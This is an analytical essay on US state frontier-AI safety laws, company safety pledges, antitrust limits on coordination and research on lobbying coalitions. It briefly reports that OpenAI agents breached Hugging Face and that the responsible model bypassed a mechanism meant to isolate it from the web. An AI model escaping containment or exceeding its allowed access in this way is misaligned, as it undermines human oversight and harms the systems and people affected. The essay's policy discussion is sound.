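Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on those risks when they release a model. The state does not prescribe what the framework contains. SB 53 has no shutdown rule, no ban on releasing dangerous models and no new liability for the harm a model does. These omissions ended most of the dispute over open weights, but left a question about modified models unresolved. Trade groups had asked Wiener to state that a developer's duties did not extend to models that others had substantially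 modified. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains no such statement, so a developer may still be unsure whether it must report an incident involving an altered copy.

The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which makes the company's published promises enforceable but also gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic worried more that companies without a legal duty would cut back their safety disclosures to keep up with competitors.

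The supporters included Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute, Common Sense Media, California's main union federation, an iron workers' council and the University of California. One reason a bill about reporting duties drew such varied support may be CalCompute, a public computing cluster that both bills proposed. Under SB 53, the body planning it would include three union representatives and four from universities and national laboratories. But that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

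Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, stresses how much the sponsors gave up after industry lobbying. The revenue threshold is the clearest example. The expert report had cautioned against thresholds based on company size, because small companies such as DeepSeek could build risky models. Trade groups quoted that warning in opposing SB 53, although the higher threshold spared many companies. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large developers, so a small company that kept an accident secret would break the law without risking that fine.

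### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute, whatever their revenue. It banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have allowed the same maximum fines for a model that cost $100 million.

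Governor Kathy Hochul offered to replace nearly all of New York's RAISE Act with the text of California's law. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* notes that her revenue threshold would exempt developers that had powerful models but little revenue yet. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators accepted California's law as the base and bargained for additions. They won a 72-hour reporting deadline and an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines would reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

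Hochul signed the original bill in December on condition that legislators adopt the changes. She signed the changes in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) states that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models have no duties as frontier developers.

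Illinois passed its own version, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition, starting in 2028, is an annual independent audit for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* called the bill bipartisan. OpenAI backed it and industry trade groups opposed it, according to da Costa's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*.

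| | SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, California (2025) | RAISE Act, New York (as amended 2026) | SB 315, Illinois (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 |
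| Main duties | Safety plan, shutdown ability, reasonable care, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Published framework, risk reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Published framework, risk reports, faster incident reports | Similar to New York, plus annual audits from 2028 and stronger internal whistleblower channels |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30%, after harm or imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
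| Open weights | Small modifiers exempt, original developer answerable for harm its model materially enabled | No separate rule and no new liability for harm | No duties for those who only use or build on others' models | Follows the California and New York model |
| Main supporters | AI safety groups, Hinton, Bengio, and Anthropic cautiously | Anthropic, AI safety groups, unions, child-safety groups | The bill's sponsors and AI safety groups | OpenAI and legislators of both parties |
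| Main opponents | Google, Meta, Y Combinator, trade groups, Li | OpenAI and trade groups | Technology industry groups, mainly to the 2025 version | Trade groups |

### How fast to report an accident

The deadline for reporting incidents remained in dispute for two years. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours after learning of one. In July 2024, Anthropic asked for 15 days, saying that in its experience such a short deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident. Wiener's August amendments kept the 72-hour deadline, but SB 53 adopted 15 days, with 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Trade groups still objected that a company might not know all the facts by then.

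New York's legislators then restored 72 hours, and da Costa reports the same deadline for Illinois. In New York, though, the 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident has occurred. A company that investigates for three weeks before deciding could report later than one in California, where the 15 days start at discovery.

Meanwhile, the definition of an incident had narrowed. SB 1047 would have counted it as an incident if a model acted on its own, without a user's request, and this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The last amendments to SB 53 limited several kinds of incident to those that caused harm. Under the enacted law, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Another category requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy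 more than $1 billion of property.

No one was hurt when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, and Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply. Wiener called that a mistake. SB 1047's older definition would probably have covered the breach if the model responsible had been large enough to fall under that bill. The reporting deadline that the two sides had fought over made no difference, because SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

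### A floor or a substitute

Supporters of regulation can argue that each weak law became a minimum for the next one. SB 53 lost its audits in September 2025, but ten months later Illinois enacted audits that will begin in 2028, two years earlier than SB 53's would have. New York shortened the deadline and tripled the fine for repeat violations. Illinois legislators said they wanted states to build a national standard together. They estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026). A legislator who copies a law that another governor has signed can argue over one new clause instead of the whole text.

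OpenAI's change of position also supports this account. After the Hugging Face breach, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed the year before (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI was under public pressure at the time, so its request shows that a stronger law has become easier to defend, but not that the company would accept every way of strengthening it.

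New York provides the best evidence for the opposite view, that a weak law relieves the pressure for a strong one. Its legislature had passed a ban on releasing dangerous models, and Hochul used California's law, SB 53, to remove it. She praised the result as a common benchmark for the leading technology states. Without SB 53 she would have had no such replacement text to offer, though she might then have vetoed the bill, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. New York's final law is stricter than California's but much weaker than the bill its legislators had passed.

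Later laws have strengthened the minimum requirements mainly by making companies disclose more, disclose it sooner, and let outsiders check. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise finds that the three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of them revived SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases or its liability for catastrophic harm. Supporters of regulation have reason to be fairly pleased with this progress, but supporters of a pause have less, unless the disclosures eventually persuade legislators to stop some AI development or releases.

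### Enforcement so far

Only California's law is in force. In August 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and on 29 September he subpoenaed OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 15 November, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

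The claim about misleading the public resembles SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. But states can also bring such claims under ordinary consumer protection law, so winning would not necessarily show that SB 53 is strong. Its fines are also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that just qualifies as large under the law, and much less for OpenAI, though fines for several violations would add up.

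How California carries out SB 53 may matter as much as the law's wording. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report by Ziosi, Cuéllar and colleagues (2026), argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. From January 2027 the state must publish yearly totals of the incidents and whistleblower reports it has reviewed, without naming companies. A low total would be weak evidence of safety, because breaches like the one at Hugging Face need not appear in it.

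The Department of Technology must also recommend by 1 January whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. Its task does not cover the definition of an incident, so Wiener's colleagues will have to revisit that clause themselves.

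## Whether AI companies belong in the coalition

OpenAI asked California for a stronger AI safety law in 2026, and within months the state sued the company for endangering the public. Safety advocates disagree about how to treat such a company. Some welcome any firm that will support a good bill, while others expect a firm that helps write the rules to favor itself.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

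In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the economist Bruce Yandle named the alliance between moral campaigners and firms that profit from the same rule. His example was laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for them on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close that day.

In the 1970s Yandle reviewed proposed federal rules, expecting to teach regulators how to choose cheaper ones. He found that many regulators already understood economics, and that some companies were afraid he would get costly rules removed. He concluded that firms often want regulation because it protects them from competitors and new technology.

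A firm can seldom ask for such protection openly. Lee explains in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to win a ban, so the Baptists' moral case mattered. Legislators could repeat that case in public, and regulators were content because the law was easy to administer. The two groups never had to meet. Such a rule tends to last because anyone trying to repeal it has to defeat both groups.

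Air pollution law provides a costlier example. In the 1970s, a new American power plant could meet the federal limit on sulphur dioxide by burning low-sulphur coal from the West, which threatened the producers and miners of high-sulphur coal in the East. Those producers and miners joined environmental groups in supporting a 1977 change to the Clean Air Act. The change in effect required every new coal plant to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulphur coal. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that this would cost billions of dollars and could make the air dirtier in some places, because utilities would keep old plants running longer. A cheaper law might have cleaned the air better than the strict one the environmentalists supported.

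The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory has limits, and Yandle called his own version "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. Nearly every law makes money for someone, so a critic can usually find a bootlegger afterwards, whether or not that bootlegger influenced the law. Finding one also doesn't show that the rule is bad. DuPont hoped to profit from replacing CFCs, but the ban was still necessary to protect the ozone layer. The theory also doesn't predict which moral arguments will succeed. Susan Dudley (2018), in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, drew on her years in government and found that the pattern is universal but the winning arguments can vary greatly between administrations.

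It is hard to separate supporters of safety rules who worry about AI's risks from those who want a commercial advantage when someone belongs to both groups. Dario Amodei worked on the risks of AI for years before he co-founded Anthropic, and he now runs a company that safety rules might help against its rivals. Nobody can measure how much each motive matters to him. It is easier to ask who would gain and lose under each rule he proposes.

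### What the companies promised

Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

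Amodei thought the 2023 pause proposals made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology with bacteria. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two of work on stronger models could greatly reduce the risk.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed that AI development should slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Axios later listed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters of Amodei's call. Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too.

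On 29 September executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes its four recommendations:

- Internal controls that track what models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, test their alignment and stop them from launching cyberattacks.
- A dedicated team to manage those controls.
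- An outside auditor to check that the controls work.
- An independent board committee to oversee the team, review the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes problems.

The accord is voluntary, although *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) notes that it leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could follow all four recommendations and still train stronger models as fast as it liked.

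Trump then put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of an AI task force (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal 2026) reports that each company must have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by the end of the year, with no penalty for missing the date. Reuters reported that minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before the standards for the audits are due.

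Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for much more on 30 November, including compulsory outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days between models. He also described Anthropic's own steps. The company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It also planned to try waiting 14 days before any model that "advances the frontier" was used in research on improving later models.

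Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to impose. He can reasonably answer that a company that waits alone falls further behind its rivals every day, while a law would delay them too. He pointed out that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the six-week delay was a real setback if Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start.

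The table lists what the six companies promised, or their leaders supported, that autumn.

| Company | Promises and support | What these leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The accord, embedded evaluators and a 14-day wait | A pause, or the longer wait that Amodei wants in law |
| OpenAI | The accord and embedded evaluators | A fixed limit on speed |
| Google | The accord, and Hassabis's support for a slowdown | A fixed limit on speed |
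| SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business | The accord, and Musk's support for a slowdown | A fixed limit on speed |
| Meta | The accord | Any slowdown |
| Nvidia | The accord | Any slowdown |

In June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism. In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that the company would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. The two statements are compatible if the mechanism is only for emergencies, but people who want a halt now cannot count on Anthropic's support.

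### Reasons to include them

AI companies know things that nobody else does, and people drafting AI laws need that knowledge. In September Amodei disclosed that AI was starting to help build its successors at Anthropic, and that the company had had incidents similar to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, though less severe. California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach because nobody was injured. An engineer who had handled a similar incident might have warned the bill's sponsors about that gap.

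Companies can also show that a rule is workable. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, so its rivals will find it harder to tell legislators that such access is impossible. Amodei calls this sort of influence a "race to the top". When recruits say they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects some candidates name a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead the other companies about what recruits want.

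Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy conflicts with the goal of slowing AI down. Amodei admits that the strategy works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If a coalition seeking a slowdown included Anthropic, one of its own members would therefore be adding to the pressure to move faster.

The best reason to include the companies may be their access to the government. Trump called existential fears about AI a hoax the day before the Pro-Human Assembly, but two weeks later he signed a safety accord with the companies' leaders. The Assembly's speakers got no comparable agreement. Altman had already discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials in July, around the time that employees of the leading companies published their letter on the subject. But the accord includes no slowdown, so either the companies' influence is limited or they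 did not use it to ask for one.

### Capture, dilution and legitimacy

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes an industry gaining control of the rules that should restrain it. Other sceptics doubt the warnings themselves. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train" about self-improving AI.

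Some parts of the plan do fit Yandle's theory. Risk assessments, outside tests and resident evaluators have large fixed costs, which are harder for a small company to pay than for Anthropic. Exempting small developers would reduce this burden, but it would also exempt any small developer with a dangerous model.

The effect of the speed limit depends on how it is defined. If the wait applies only to models that advance the industry's frontier, it mostly restrains the leader, and the companies behind it can catch up. If it applies to any model much stronger than the same company's previous one, everyone waits and the leader keeps its lead. Anthropic's voluntary wait uses the frontier definition, which is worse for a company near the front. Sacks's charge would be stronger if Anthropic later lobbied for the other definition.

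Amodei's views on lawsuits and state laws are also hard to reconcile with regulatory capture, since a company seeking it would ask for protection from both. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Amodei also thinks a federal law should mostly set minimum standards and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with him on both points, though he criticised other parts of the essay.

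Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, gives a fair account of the companies' motives. After a closed meeting with senior developers, she believed their concern was genuine but still thought it reasonable to ask whether it also served their competitive interests. She found the warnings much harder to dismiss after Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned over the race towards self-improving AI. Coxon gave up his job, which is better evidence of sincere fear than an executive's essay.

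Even a sincere company can weaken a measure. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's plan for "reverse federalism" would have copied state laws into federal law and then pre-empted the states. None of those laws bans the release of a dangerous model, so the states could have lost the chance to add such a ban.

Anthropic's position has become stricter over time. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted the government to block or reverse unsafe releases. But Anthropic's framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month, still proposed "surgical" pre-emption, which would have let states regulate subjects such as child safety but not the specific safety functions that the federal law covered. By November, Amodei wanted the federal law to be a floor that states could exceed.

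Companies can also turn against rules that once protected them, and Yandle listed technological change among the reasons. AT&T, for example, found that new technology offered more growth in fields that regulation barred it from entering. An AI company might likewise support a waiting period while its researchers still do most of the work, and oppose it once its models can do the work themselves. Several members of the US Climate Action Partnership left while its bill was still before the Senate, so a coalition should avoid making concessions that are worthwhile only if a company stays.

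The accord shows a milder form of dilution. Deutscher notes that the signatories already followed several of its recommendations, and that such safeguards do not always work. The OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But an auditor who checks a company's controls may never see how it trains its models, which is much of what Amodei wants evaluators to watch. A legislator who thought auditors and embedded evaluators were equivalent might see less need for a law.

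In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects on grounds of legitimacy. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and grants that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race while preparing to go public, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. The Future of Life Institute had a similar worry when it kept companies out of the New Orleans meeting.

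This objection is about who should make the decisions, so companies can still help by testifying, giving evaluators access and endorsing bills that other people have written. In practice, helping is hard to separate from deciding, because a company that offers its endorsement in return for amendments is partly writing the bill. Anthropic made such an offer on SB 1047 in a public letter. Other allies could ask for the same openness, so that they know which clauses a company obtained in return for its support.

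### The antitrust obstacle

Axios described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. They might all be safer if they slowed down together, but any company that slowed alone could lose customers and investors to the others. The obvious solution is an agreement, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

Good intentions are a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association's ban on members bidding against one another on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. A judge could reject a similar argument from AI companies that had agreed to delay better products.

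On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The claim looks weak if it rests only on public statements, because plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and competitors may generally campaign together for a law. Altman's promise to follow Anthropic in letting evaluators in comes closer to an agreement, but that step does not by itself deprive customers of anything. A private meeting at which the companies all adopted the same waiting period would be much riskier legally.

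Amodei had written in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Each was right about a different step, because a company can admit evaluators by itself but cannot limit its rivals' pace.

In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption for AI safety talks between companies. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. One reason for caution is a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using their joint work on pollution controls to delay the equipment. The companies settled without a trial. A broad exemption could similarly let AI companies agree to put off expensive safeguards.

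Under the accord, company representatives will meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Federal Trade Commission helps enforce antitrust law, so its chairman's role in the task force may make a federal case less likely, but customers could still sue. A statute that imposed the same wait on every frontier developer would remove this antitrust risk, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than agreeing among themselves. Companies that sincerely want to slow down together therefore need votes in Congress, and so have a reason to seek allies outside the industry.

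### Money in the elections

While the companies' leaders were agreeing about safety, some of them were funding opposite sides in the elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors light national rules in place of state ones, started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who later signed the White House Accord for the company. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million, mostly on state races.

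Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up a network called Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. They hoped to raise at least $50 million. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which is part of the network.

Company money helped the safety advocates compete, but it also strained relations with their allies. When Carson's side opposed Bernie Sanders's candidate in North Carolina, Sanders's supporters could reasonably ask whether they were facing safety advocates or an AI company.

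The Democrats' House victory in November does not show which side's money worked better, because both networks supported candidates in both parties. Counting victories would not settle it either, since a committee can improve its record by backing likely winners. Leading the Future has not yet achieved its main goal, pre-emption. Congress left it out of the defence bill four months after the committee started, and had still not passed it a year later.

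## Whether broad coalitions win, and what breadth costs

Congress has so far refused to pre-empt state AI laws, and the groups that opposed pre-emption had little in common. Their variety may have helped them win, but varied coalitions also lose. Unions, health workers, tribal leaders and environmentalists campaigned together for Washington State's carbon fee in 2018 and were defeated. Political scientists who have compared many coalitions have found that varied alliances do better only under some conditions.

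### What lobbying studies have found

Wiebke Marie Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019) examines 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It tests whether coalitions attained more of the policy they wanted when they combined different kinds of members, such as business associations and charities. More diverse coalitions had significantly more success on salient issues, meaning those that drew a lot of lobbying, but less success on quiet issues.

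Junk suggests two reasons why breadth helps a coalition more on prominent issues. Politicians worry more about a backlash when many groups are watching, so they value a sign of wide support. Members of a mixed coalition also have more reason to settle their differences when they face strong competition. On a quiet issue, they still have to meet and compromise, but they gain less from it.

Committees in the US Congress drop most bills without marking them up, that is, without working through the text and voting on changes. Geoffrey Lorenz, a political scientist at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, compared more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014, using records of which organisations had publicly supported or opposed each one. He reports in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* that committees were more likely to take up a bill if its supporters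 came from many different industries and causes. Large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones, other things being equal, and campaign contributions made almost no difference.

Lorenz thinks committee chairs use a varied list of supporters to guess whether a bill could survive the later stages. Varied supporters also have ties to more legislators' districts. The link between varied support and committee attention was stronger when different parties controlled the two chambers or the presidency, because a bill then has to satisfy more people. Washington will be divided in this way from January, when Democrats take over the House. If the pattern holds, endorsements from ten more AI safety groups would do little for Lori Trahan's frontier AI bill, while one from an iron workers' council like the one that backed California's SB 53 might do more. Most bills that get a committee's attention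 still fail, however.

Lorenz illustrates the idea with two Republican bills from 2017. The opponents of the health care bill, which failed, were much more varied than its supporters. The opponents of the tax bill, which passed, outnumbered its supporters but were less varied. The examples fit his theory, but Republicans in Congress also found it easier to agree on cutting taxes than on replacing a health care system.

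Maraam Dwidar, then at the University of Texas, studied coalitions' influence on federal agencies, which must publish draft rules and consider public comments before issuing final ones. She collected comments that groups had signed together on about 350 rules from about 90 agencies, and measured how much of the comments' wording appeared in the final rules. In the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), she distinguishes organisationally diverse coalitions, such as a company like Sony working with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), from bipartisan ones, such as the ACLU working with the National Rifle Association. Organisationally diverse coalitions had significantly more influence on the rules, but she found no such advantage for bipartisan ones.

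Dwidar's result suggests that putting Sanders and Bannon on one stage may do little to move officials. A teachers' union and a software company that agreed on the text of a rule might do better. But the result is about agencies, and a senator who needs votes from both parties may care much more about bipartisan support than a civil servant does.

Dwidar's published article, *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021), also conflicts with Junk's on quiet issues. Dwidar found that coalitions had more influence on agencies when the policy attracted little attention. This may be because American agencies must respond to comments even when the public isn't watching, while elected politicians can ignore letters on subjects no voter follows. Measuring influence by shared wording may also detect technical corrections better than large policy choices. If Dwidar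 is right about agencies, a mixed coalition could still be useful after an AI law passes, when officials quietly decide what counts as a reportable incident.

John Heinz and colleagues (1993) found no relationship between a coalition's size and its success in American lobbying. *United in fear* (Hanegraaff and Pritoni, 2019) reports that most studies of whether coalitions increase influence found no effect or a negative one. These results are compatible with Junk's and Lorenz's, because working in a coalition may not help the average group much even if varied coalitions do better than uniform ones.

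### Why varied coalitions may only look stronger

All these studies compare coalitions that groups chose to form, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Hanegraaff and Pritoni surveyed about 3,000 interest groups in six European countries and at the European Union. Groups formed coalitions more often if they thought they had less influence than their possible allies or feared running out of money. If mostly weak groups join coalitions, coalitions can look useless even when every member gains from joining.

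The size of this bias is unclear. *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, by Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano, reviews 80 articles published between 1985 and 2023 and finds mixed support for the idea that coalitions are a weapon of the weak. Strong groups also join under some conditions. Groups may also join late to share the credit for a bill that already seems likely to pass, which would make varied coalitions look more effective than they are.

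A bill's content can also make broad coalitions look more effective than they are. Suppose Congress considers 50 mild bills and 50 strict ones. It passes 40% of the mild bills and 10% of the strict ones, whoever supports them. Mild bills are easier to support, so 40 of them attract a varied coalition, compared with 10 of the strict ones. Bills with varied coalitions would then pass 34% of the time, and the rest 16%.

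| | Bills with varied support | Passed | Bills with narrow support | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 40 | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| Strict | 10 | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 17 (34%) | 50 | 8 (16%) |

Bills with varied support pass about twice as often in this invented example, although the support has no effect. Something similar may have happened in California. SB 53 had many more kinds of supporters than SB 1047, but it also required much less of the companies. Nobody can tell from the two bills how much each difference contributed to the governor's signature.

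The studies also don't measure what members gave up before they started lobbying. A coalition that bargained its demand down from a licensing requirement to a reporting requirement, and then won the reporting requirement, would count as a success. Researchers could partly separate the effect of breadth from the effect of a weaker demand by sending legislators' offices the same bill with different lists of supporters. That would test whether broader support persuades the offices, but not whether it is worth the concessions.

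Lorenz and Dwidar define a coalition as a set of groups that take the same side on one bill or sign the same comment. Their findings therefore support building a diverse coalition around one specific text, but provide little support for a long platform such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose 33 principles will never all be marked up by a single committee.

### Whether a demand for a ban helps moderates

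Some supporters of modest AI laws welcome allies who demand a ban, because an extreme group may make everyone else look reasonable. Sociologists call the extreme group a movement's radical flank.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in all. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, while the researchers varied whether the other group had radical aims and whether it used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Participants supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics, but radical aims did not have this effect. Compared with a group that used radical tactics, the moderates seemed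 less radical, so participants identified with them more.

This is a problem for the usual argument about AI. Sanders and Casar have a radical aim, but they are pursuing it by introducing a bill, which is a conventional tactic. The experiments give little reason to expect that their proposed ban will make audits or incident reports more popular. They suggest that activists blockading an AI company's offices might have that effect, but the participants only read descriptions, and few people follow a movement closely enough to tell its groups apart.

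In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the effect in a real campaign. In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, a British group opposed to new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days. The researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental group, and to support it more. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%.

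That is a small change, and the protests may not have caused all of it. A United Nations climate summit opened in Egypt the same week, so people who followed the news were hearing more about climate change anyway. Still, the disruption does not seem to have done Friends of the Earth the harm many moderates would have feared.

Both studies measured sympathy for organisations, not whether a legislature passed a moderate law. Sympathy for Friends of the Earth does not settle how a member of parliament should vote on an oil field licence.

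A demand for a ban could also leave opponents worse off if they refuse a compromise, as the threat of agency regulation did for the American companies that accepted a cap on carbon emissions. But that threat was credible, and the Sanders and Casar bill is unlikely to pass, so a company risks little by ignoring it. The timing does not support this theory either. The FRONTIER Act came two months before the proposed ban, and Trahan offered to strengthen it only after an election that had improved her bargaining position anyway.

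Calling for a ban may also frighten possible allies. If the same groups campaign for incident reports and a ban, supporters of continued development have reason to see the reports as a first step towards the ban. On present evidence, calling for a ban probably does little to help a moderate AI law pass, and it could help or hurt that law if the ban started to gain votes.

### The argument for breadth

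*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by da Rui and Fournes, makes the most detailed case for a broad movement. Maxime Fournes is the chief executive of PauseAI, so the essay is also a fundraising appeal, but its argument does not depend on that. It argues that experts can convince a politician that AI might be catastrophic, but the politician may still do nothing because no voters are asking for action. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support.

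Her remark alone is weak evidence, since a politician who says she needs more public support may be declining politely. The argument is more convincing when industry is lobbying on the other side. A legislator who privately favours a rule can easily drop it if only a few experts will notice, but not if organised voters in the district are keeping track.

da Rui and Fournes borrow a test from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought movements impress politicians by showing worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A broad movement gains numbers but finds unity harder. PauseAI tries to get both by recruiting across the political spectrum behind a single demand, a pause on advanced general-purpose AI under a binding treaty. It has two ways of reaching people who do not yet share its main fear. One of its campaigns starts from worries about jobs and leads on to catastrophic risk. It also organised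 a march in London in February with groups that focus on present harms. About 300 people took part, and the organisers report that marchers who had come because of present harms ended up supporting a pause.

They don't report how many people changed their minds. People who have spent an afternoon marching behind placards demanding a pause are also unusually easy to persuade of one. A better test would be to ask the same people a few months later whether they had written to a representative about a pause or about something else.

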